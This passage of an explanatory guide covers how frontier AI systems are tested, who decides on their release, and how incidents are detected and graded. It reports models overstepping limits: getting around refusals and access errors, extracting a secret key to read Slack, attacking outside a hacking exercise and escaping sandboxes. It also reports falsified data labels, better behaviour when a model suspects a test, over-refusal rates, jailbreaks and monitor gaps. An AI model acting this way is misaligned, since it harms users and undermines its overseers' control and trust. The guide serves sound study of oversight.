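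Sometimes testers cannot examine the version that the public will use. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, a single technique that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking whether the final version of them worked.

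Other weaknesses appear only after release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately cautious safeguards, but a jailbreak technique later prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by 1 July the model was back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That percentage measures protection against one known technique, and the next may be quite different.

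Developers could raise a model's refusal scores by making it refuse more requests of every kind, so testers also need to count the legitimate requests it refuses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured both. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused more harmless requests, allowing 95.3% of them compared with 99% for Sol.

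### Testing for unauthorized actions

A model can do harm without an attacker if it treats every obstacle as something to get around. OpenAI tested for this by giving Astra ordinary work tasks and putting obstacles in its way. Codex has a second model that reviews certain commands and can refuse them. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the working environment, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra also ignored the bait in a test that OpenAI built after the July incident.

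These tests use artificial situations, so OpenAI also took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff and simulated how each model would have continued them. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service without permission and used it to read Slack messages. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flagged runs, not counting any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

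Testers have to decide what the model had permission to do, and the result can depend heavily on that decision. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into somebody else's open-source project. The instructions in those runs did not mention the internet, so a tester who took silence as permission would have passed all 60. When the instructions more explicitly put the internet off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500.

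On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both claims can be correct, because a model may respect explicit refusals more reliably than its predecessor and still go further without permission where nobody has stated a rule. OpenAI had revised its system card on 9 September to emphasize that a test without failures does not establish how the model will behave in other settings.

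Anthropic tests its models for similar behaviour. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, in controlled tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to leave its sandbox, the closed environment that confines it.

### Testing the model or the whole product

Most of the figures above describe a model without the safeguards that surround it in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls this standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Testing this way makes sense because, with the safeguards on, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that a classifier blocked it. Reviewers need to know which, because an attacker may find a way past the classifier.

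Customers use a product, which may be safer or more dangerous than the model inside it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming focuses too narrowly on models. It proposes a second level of testing that covers the whole system, from the decision to use AI through design, data and deployment to retirement. This requires people who understand the business and the law as well as people who can write clever prompts. System testing would also cover the ordinary code around the model, such as the address check that Meta blamed for its breach.

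A product can differ substantially from its underlying model even without outside tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In the earlier Fable 5, the safeguards passed queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained at launch. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on those topics through the public product would sometimes have been measuring Opus 4.8.

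Astra's protection also depends on how a customer connects to it. In many settings, OpenAI's monitor can pause a conversation when it detects a serious unauthorized action. Some API requests can't be linked into one conversation. The monitor can still check them and raise an alert, but it cannot automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI does not apply the monitor at all in an older interface where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. A test in ChatGPT would therefore not show how well the safeguards work for a company that builds its own agent on Astra. That company has to test its own product with its tools and data connected.

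### What a clean result means

The phone company's testers made 300 attempts to take over an account after the engineers had added safeguards, and none succeeded. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much confidence such a result deserves. Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

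The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so the company's clean result is compatible with as many as 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 attempts are too few to show it. The testers would need 30,000 clean attempts to lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, and three million to lower it to one in a million.

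The rule of 3/n gives an upper bound only for conditions similar to those tested. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. In 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing, which puts the upper bound for those conditions at 0.015%. In another 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times. That rate, 0.17%, is more than ten times the bound, although only the prompt had changed.

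The attempts must also be independent, and in red teaming they seldom are. If the phone company's testers tried 15 tricks 20 times each, their 300 attempts would give them a good idea of how the agent handles those 15 tricks. As evidence about tricks in general, they would have only 15 trials, and the upper bound would be nearly 20%. The number of different methods is often more informative than the number of attempts, but it is harder to count because two prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness.

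Real attackers make the problem worse because they read the agent's refusal, change their approach and try again, so each attempt depends on the one before. Once something works, they repeat it and tell others, as when instructions for the attack on Meta's tool spread on Telegram. The agent might almost never fail for five weeks and then fail almost every time someone pastes in the right paragraph, so an average failure rate of 1% would not describe either period.

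For deliberate attacks, the phone company needs to know how long a skilled person takes to find the first trick that works, and how much damage follows before someone stops it. Red teaming can give a rough estimate of the time, but the damage depends mostly on other safeguards. If ordinary software enforces a $50 limit on credits, the limit will hold whatever the attacker gets the model to say. A limit on the number of credits per hour would cap the total loss, and the manager on call can switch the credits off. These measures are much cheaper than three million test attempts, and they also help against tricks that no tester thought of. They need testing too, because ordinary software has bugs.

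### Testing time and developers' replies

Outside testers often have very little time. Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, and had high-volume access with the model's reasoning visible for only two of them. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better. Because Astra often suspected this and the testing period was short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The AI Security Institute also ran short of time and could not finish testing how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent. Astra needed 41 hours in total to break into the released version of one browser, so testers with three days could not have run two such attempts one after the other.

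Developers reply that automation lets them do much more testing in the same number of days. One part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single GPU, not counting the computing used by the attackers. The automated attackers could also read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier for them to find than for an outsider. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once its estimate is precise or stable enough, which should help testers make better use of a short period.

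Automation is a good way to increase the number of attacks tried, but it is less effective at broadening the range of methods, because an automated attacker tends to try the kinds of attack its design and training favor. That is one reason to keep human experts and outsiders involved. Deeper access can help them get more done in their limited time. For earlier tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the Institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and selectively disabled other protections so that the testers could probe each part of the system separately.

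OpenAI also replies that it treats its capability results as a lower bound on what the model can do, which is right. By the same reasoning, safeguard results are an upper bound on how well the safeguards work, because a better attacker could get through more often than the testers did. A cautious reviewer would therefore assume that Astra can do at least what it did in the browser test, and that it will refuse at most 91.5% of jailbreaks as difficult as the ones OpenAI tried.

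OpenAI continues to look for jailbreaks after releasing Astra, and a team is available around the clock to investigate reports and fix the problems they find. Continued testing makes up for some of what the testers could not do in three days, provided that OpenAI learns of a new jailbreak before many attackers do.

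## Who decides whether a system may ship

Testing leaves gaps, and somebody has to decide whether to release a system despite them. At the phone company, the head of security decides. Her decision is only advisory if a colleague who disagrees, such as the sales director, can launch the agent anyway.

People involved in a release can hold four powers over it. Someone with the power to advise can recommend a decision, but others are free to ignore it. Someone with the power to approve must say yes before the release can go ahead. Someone with a veto can stop a release that others have approved. Someone with the power to delay can hold a release back for a fixed time or until the company meets a condition.

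An approver can block a release by doing nothing, but someone with a veto has to act, so they need to hear about the release in time and see the evidence. How much power a delay gives someone depends on what ends it. If the phone company must wait until the head of security is satisfied, she has something close to a veto, whereas a ten-day wait gives her ten days to persuade someone. All of these powers are weaker if the decision-maker can replace the person who holds them.

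### The chain at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, advises on whether a model should be released. Its members read one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, they can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower terms of release. OpenAI wants their recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

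Company leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the release decision and accepts the residual risk. It can decide without the group's participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. Short terms bring in fresh perspectives, but they also mean that the people who wanted a release soon decide whether to reappoint a member who opposed it.

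The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework doesn't mention a power to delay, and the committee made only formal requests both times it sought a delay. A request is weaker than an order, but leaders know the board could reverse their approval.

The framework sets no waiting period between leadership's approval and the release, which could undermine the board's power to reverse the decision. If OpenAI released a model an hour after approving it, the board could reverse the decision only by withdrawing a model customers were already using. The committee's final review, which its chair, Zico Kolter, mentioned in court, suggests that major releases don't work this way. But that protection comes from practice, which is easier to change than a written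 rule.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places the Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, and gives the board of OpenAI Ireland oversight of the most serious risks for European purposes.

Each senior reviewer of OpenAI's training runs can veto a run, which gives these reviewers more power than the Safety Advisory Group has. OpenAI may be more willing to grant a veto over training runs than over releases because stopping a run wastes computing time, while blocking a release also disappoints customers and investors. But pressure from customers and investors is also why a release needs a firm check.

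For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for releasing the model. It does not promise to publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so the public might never find out if leadership overruled the group. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information.

The group also depends on the staff who write its reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relays a Financial Times report from August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, which OpenAI disputed. The article also offers a reason to spread the work around: a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. That does happen in large organizations, but an advisory group still needs someone whose main job is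 to bring it bad news.

The chain may soon change. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic has given a safety official a share in approving releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as of May 2025. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and to a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions. Before the company went ahead, the two shared their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.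 Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who made them. The two roles are hard to combine because an officer who helps make a decision is badly placed to criticize it.

Anthropic has issued five versions of the policy since then. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and describes the company's governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. The company has added Risk Reports, which set out the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026) records that since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports and has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This power to veto a reviewer is much narrower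 than a veto over a release, but it is still useful because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones.

The rules that decision-makers must follow have changed more than the chain itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy included a commitment to pause that covered deployment as well as development. Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. A later clarification adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Critics who could once tell Anthropic that its own policy required it to stop now have to persuade it that stopping would be wise.

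Less is public about the other two developers. Google DeepMind's framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework, but it doesn't make clear whether these bodies advise or oversee. The company treats outside input on its safeguards as optional. It "aims to" tell government authorities if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses a material risk to public safety, but does not commit to doing so.

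Microsoft was the only one of the twelve companies in the study to name explicit risk owners, senior executives to whom it delegates authority over risk. Its framework is also subject to independent internal audit, although Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework does not clearly define the role.

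The table compares the four developers. "None reported" means that Stelling and colleagues do not identify anyone who holds that power. The company may have an unpublished internal rule.

| Power over a release | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams and outside experts, in some circumstances | Outside experts, if the company asks them | None reported |
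| Approve | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None reported | Senior executives with delegated authority |
| Veto | Board, by reversing a decision | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Delay | Board committee, which has formally requested it twice | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Most of the gaps are in the two lower rows. All four companies have a process for approving a release, but only OpenAI has publicly identified who can reverse an approval. Stelling and colleagues also found that, across the industry, it was usually unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

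### What twelve frameworks promise

The SaferAI study covers every company that had published a safety framework after promising one at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. SaferAI drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave more weight to those it considered more important. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

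The assessment covers twelve companies and 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention a practice, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

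| Company | Overall | Governance | Protocol for release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 75% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | At least 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | At least 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | At least 50% |
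| Naver | 10% | 18% | At least 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% |

The median overall score is 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the gap comes from companies not doing what a competitor has already promised. This is especially true of governance, where the same approach would yield 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

Within decision-making, the companies scored highest on protocols for release decisions, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. The score measures how clearly a company explains who decides and on what basis, so a company whose chief executive decides alone can score well by saying so. Scores for independent checks were much lower. Only G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had a dedicated management committee for risk. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies, including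 OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI scored 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board oversight, but only 50% for having people who can challenge management, partly because leadership can decide without the group.

Scores for escalation procedures varied more. NVIDIA scored 75%, partly because it committed to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%, although xAI left itself discretion at every step. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. In April 2025, OpenAI gave drills lower priority in favour of continuous red teaming of its safeguards. Red teaming can show whether a safeguard fails, but it doesn't test whether staff respond in an emergency, as a drill does.

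These scores measure written promises. A company could score well while ignoring its promises, or score badly because its document is vague even though its practices are careful. As an example of a broken promise, the study cites xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would have contained them. The study also checked only whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is any good. In addition, SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third overall and top on several governance criteria. The study is therefore good evidence of what outsiders can hold each company to, but much weaker evidence of which company is safest.

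Anthropic's 34% score is for a policy it has since replaced. The new Risk Reports and outside reviews would probably raise the score, but the company's retreat from its commitment to pause would probably lower it, because Anthropic was one of only four companies to score as high as 50% for promising to stop if its safeguards fell short. OpenAI's score will also be out of date once the company finishes rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

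### What say outsiders have

Outside testers advise OpenAI on its releases but do not decide them. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI brings them in if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Their findings form part of the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI chooses whether to use outside testers and which ones, and then decides whether to release the system. In December 2025, it announced another source of advice, the Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton reported would bring in experienced security practitioners to work closely with its teams.

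In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organizations a place inside the company, where they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms cover how to settle disputes, what conflicts of interest the assessors must disclose and when they can publish.

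Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

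The restriction on conversations is the more serious problem. An assessor with access to a model can test what the company already thinks is worth testing. A worried engineer can tell the assessor what the company has overlooked, but may not want to if the employer hears about it first. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, but a confidentiality agreement covering everything the assessors hear would protect those secrets while interfering less with the assessors' work.

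None of this gives the assessors a veto, but they can publish their findings. According to NPR, one recent outside report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development led to calls for new regulation. A company that ignores a public warning risks its reputation. But if the assessors can publish only after the release, the warning comes too late to affect the decision to ship.

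Outside auditors are also due to have a role. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before the standards they should check against are settled.

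The scope of an audit matters more than the auditor's independence. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to an outside compliance review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had received the right reports and signed the right forms, but would have no say on whether releasing the model had been a mistake.

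Governments have stronger tools, though they have not always used them before a release. The US imposed export controls after the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, when the model had already launched, so the controls worked more like a product recall than a release gate.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for outsiders to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. These institutions' findings would still be only advisory unless a law gave them weight. Anthropic goes further in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which concludes that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to make the final judgment on which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate.

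In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause. A power over training would apply earlier than a release gate, before the company had a finished product it was eager to sell.

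David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks has a point about costs, because a large company can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than a small rival can. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, which recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary compliance work. An exemption would not remove the danger that the biggest companies help to write the tests they have to pass. That danger is an argument for keeping the companies away from the drafting, but it does not show that the government should be unable to block a dangerous model.

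### Whether a company should judge its own release

The first argument against letting developers judge their own systems is financial. A developer that holds a model back loses sales and may lose its lead, and it pays for any safeguard it decides is necessary. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight in other high-risk industries helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety, and that the lack of it in AI may matter more as models become more capable.

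Pressure to ship can affect the rules as well as individual release decisions. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability, and the final framework, published that August, contained no specific capability thresholds. This does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because its model had crossed them, but an outside body with the original draft could at least have required an explanation.

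A less suspicious example comes from Anthropic, which published a review of its own compliance in October 2024. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months in the new version of its policy, explaining that rushed tests are worse tests. That reason is sensible, and most companies would not have published the lapses at all. But Anthropic was still judging its own lapses and setting its own deadlines.

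Defenders of the present arrangement reply first that developers know their models best. Developers have the weights, the training records and the staff who built the system, whereas Apollo had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. Even developers can find the evidence hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. An outsider with less information would presumably find the question harder.

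This is a good reason to let developers gather the evidence but a weaker one for letting them decide alone, because a stake in the outcome does the most damage when the judgment is subjective. Developers' knowledge of their own systems is also limited. The OpenAI model that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 was running without the monitoring that might have caught it. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

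Speed is another argument for letting companies decide. A company can assemble the relevant people in an afternoon, while a government agency may need weeks to find qualified staff and agree on a procedure. Delay does harm when a model would help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. But companies have sometimes moved faster by testing less. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation can replace much repetitive testing, but it does not give experienced reviewers more time to think about a strange result.

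Speed matters more when a system is already running and doing harm. At a release gate, OpenAI could take 25 days after its first warning about Astra to judge that the safeguards were good enough. An outside body with the same evidence could have used much of that time to form its own view.

The third defence of letting the chief executive decide is accountability, since everyone knows whom to blame. When a developer, an auditor and an agency share the decision, each can claim to have relied on the others, which is a real weakness of shared approval. Yet a chief executive is accountable only to people who can see what happened. OpenAI's board can demand the Safety Advisory Group's reports, but the public cannot, so it has no way to tell whether the advisers all supported a release or opposed it.

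The companies' record does not show that they always choose profit. OpenAI's board committee has asked for delays, and the company held back Astra when it could not rule out a Critical capability, though it later released the model anyway. These cases show that internal checks can slow a release by weeks, but they are little evidence of what a company would do if it should give up a product for a year.

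Giving someone outside the chief executive's control the power to delay a release would answer much of the criticism with fairly few drawbacks. The developer would still use its expertise to produce the evidence and make the decision, and the chief executive would still answer for the result. The outsider would receive the reports, including any dissent, and have a fixed number of days to object before the release. The company would then know the objections before going ahead, and other people would know them too. The outsider could not stop a company determined to proceed, so this arrangement would be inadequate for the most dangerous models, for which the case for an outside veto is stronger.

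### When a rival releases a risky model

Competition makes it harder for a developer to judge its own models. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

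The reasoning behind the clause is sound in some cases. If anyone can download a rival's model that writes a certain kind of attack, an OpenAI model that refuses to do so prevents little harm, and its refusals may hinder people defending against the attack. The argument depends on the attacker being able to get the same help elsewhere. It fails if OpenAI's model is better at the task, or if the rival soon fixes its safeguards or withdraws its model.

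Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this, since OpenAI's safeguards could not become weaker than the worst developer's. But they could weaken a great deal and still be slightly better than those of a company with almost none.

The test of overall risk has a similar weakness. Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack from 1% to 5%. OpenAI might estimate that loosening its own safeguards would add another 0.5 percentage points, and judge that increase not meaningful. If five developers honestly applied the test, made the same calculation and loosened their safeguards, they would add 2.5 points between them, assuming the risks simply added up. That is more than the entire risk before the rival's release.

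Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment and examine whatever it shared about the two companies' safeguards, but they could not easily check OpenAI's own estimate of overall risk. The public announcement is probably the most useful of these conditions, because it would give critics, customers and the board a chance to object.

A rival's release may also affect OpenAI's decisions in ways the announcement doesn't cover. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models as one of its ordinary sources of evidence when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A risky release by a rival could therefore make the same safeguards look more adequate without a formal change to the requirements, and so without a public notice. OpenAI could close this gap by stating in each system card how much weight its reviewers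 gave to other companies' models.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta judged themselves partly against their competitors. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a clause similar to OpenAI's, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent ones. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability already available elsewhere might not count.

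Anthropic's current policy also commits the company to following its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This gives rivals a reason to improve, whereas OpenAI's clause only limits how far it will lower its own safeguards in response to theirs. But each company has to know what safeguards its competitors really have, and a competitor has good reason to overstate them. An auditor who could examine several developers and publish comparable findings would make both commitments easier to keep and to check.

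## How an AI security event is detected, graded and escalated

Once a system is running, staff need to know who looks at a warning, who declares an incident and who can switch the system off. At the phone company, the monitor issued a warning at 2:10 on Sunday morning, and the duty manager disabled credits 21 minutes later.

Three frameworks describe the steps from warning to repair: the Coalition for Secure AI's October 2025 framework, Microsoft's 2026 guidance and OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI has published only an outline of its plan.

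### Detection and first review

The phone company's monitor counted credits, which have a normal rate that software can check, but harmful text is harder to count. Microsoft notes that conventional security tools monitor logins, network traffic and file changes, whereas an AI incident may first appear as strange outputs, a burst of complaints or a shift in a classifier's confidence scores. A company that doesn't watch for these signs may learn about the problem from social media. Because of privacy settings, many AI systems also keep few records and delete them early, so investigators may be unable to establish what a user saw. Microsoft therefore advises companies to settle the conflict between privacy and record-keeping before an incident.

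People detect incidents too. OpenAI lists employees, users, regulators and the press as sources of warnings, alongside its automated monitoring. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, recommends a channel for reports from affected outsiders. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) Someone on duty has to read those reports, because an engineer who finds another company's agent inside a server at midnight needs help before customer support opens the form on Monday.

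The people who first see a warning may also fail to escalate it. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's technical report, one of the company's teams saw agents communicating through a message board in late May 2026, weeks before the July breach, and did not tell anyone more senior.

The analyst on duty reviews the event first, looking for an innocent explanation and for signs of how far the problem extends. The phone company's analyst spotted the pasted paragraph by reading only twenty conversations, but could have missed a rarer attack. If an attack appears in one conversation in twenty, a random sample of twenty has a 36% chance of containing no examples of it. Reading only conversations that ended in a credit would be better, because fraud would be more concentrated there.

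The analyst also has to work out what kind of event this is. The US agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The agencies count behaviour caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed, so the phone company's fraudulent credits are a security incident but not a control incident. The difference affects the repair, because blocking the attacker may help when there is one, but if an agent exceeds its permissions unprompted, there is no attacker to block and every copy of the agent may do the same. At 2:10 nobody may know which kind of event it is, but removing the agent's ability to issue credits stops the fraudulent credits in either case.

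### Why a false alarm should carry no penalty

Analysts have two reasons to wait before escalating a possible security event. Waking the duty manager over a billing error is embarrassing, and an analyst who waits until morning may never learn that an earlier call would have saved the company money. This is why Microsoft wants companies to expect early warnings and not penalize them.

A little arithmetic shows how often a sensible analyst should be wrong. Let p be the probability that the event is real, F the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of missing or delaying a real one. The analyst should call when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of calling:

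p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + L)

If a missed incident does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary call, the analyst should call whenever the chance that the event is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Among events that barely meet this threshold, about 50 of every 51 calls will be false alarms. A manager who rates analysts by the share of their calls that prove justified will push them to wait for far more evidence, and some real incidents will continue while they wait.

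The Coalition for Secure AI applies the same principle after an incident, with a "blameless" review that looks for faults in the process rather than someone to punish. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* extends the principle to companies, proposing that governments pilot legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.

Too many false alarms can lead to worse decisions, because people are woken every night. But penalizing false alarms discourages accurate warnings too. If the same monitor keeps raising false alarms, the company should fix it or give the analyst better information for checking its alerts.

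### Grading severity

Security teams have traditionally graded incidents by measures such as how many records leaked. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends also weighing what the system is used for, who is affected and what kind of content it produced. A model that gives wrong medical advice is more dangerous than one that gives equally wrong answers in a trivia game.

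Companies also need categories for harms that older schemes leave out, such as dangerous instructions or abuse aimed at a particular group. If analysts file all of these under "other", nobody may notice five similar cases arriving in a week. But more categories make the first review harder, and Microsoft warns that they will confuse staff not trained to use them.

The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to consider an incident's severity, how far the damage could spread, the company's legal exposure and the effect on customers or patients. Each company still has to turn such a list into grades. The phone company might use three:

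- Low: a fault that is doing no continuing harm. The engineers deal with it on Monday.
- Medium: continuing harm that staff know how to stop. The analyst calls the duty manager within 15 minutes.
- High: harm that staff can't stop, or strangers getting into customers' accounts. The analyst also calls the head of security at once.

The fraudulent credits count as a medium incident. If the same pasted paragraph had also persuaded the agent to send password-reset links, the grade would be high, even if the company had lost less money.

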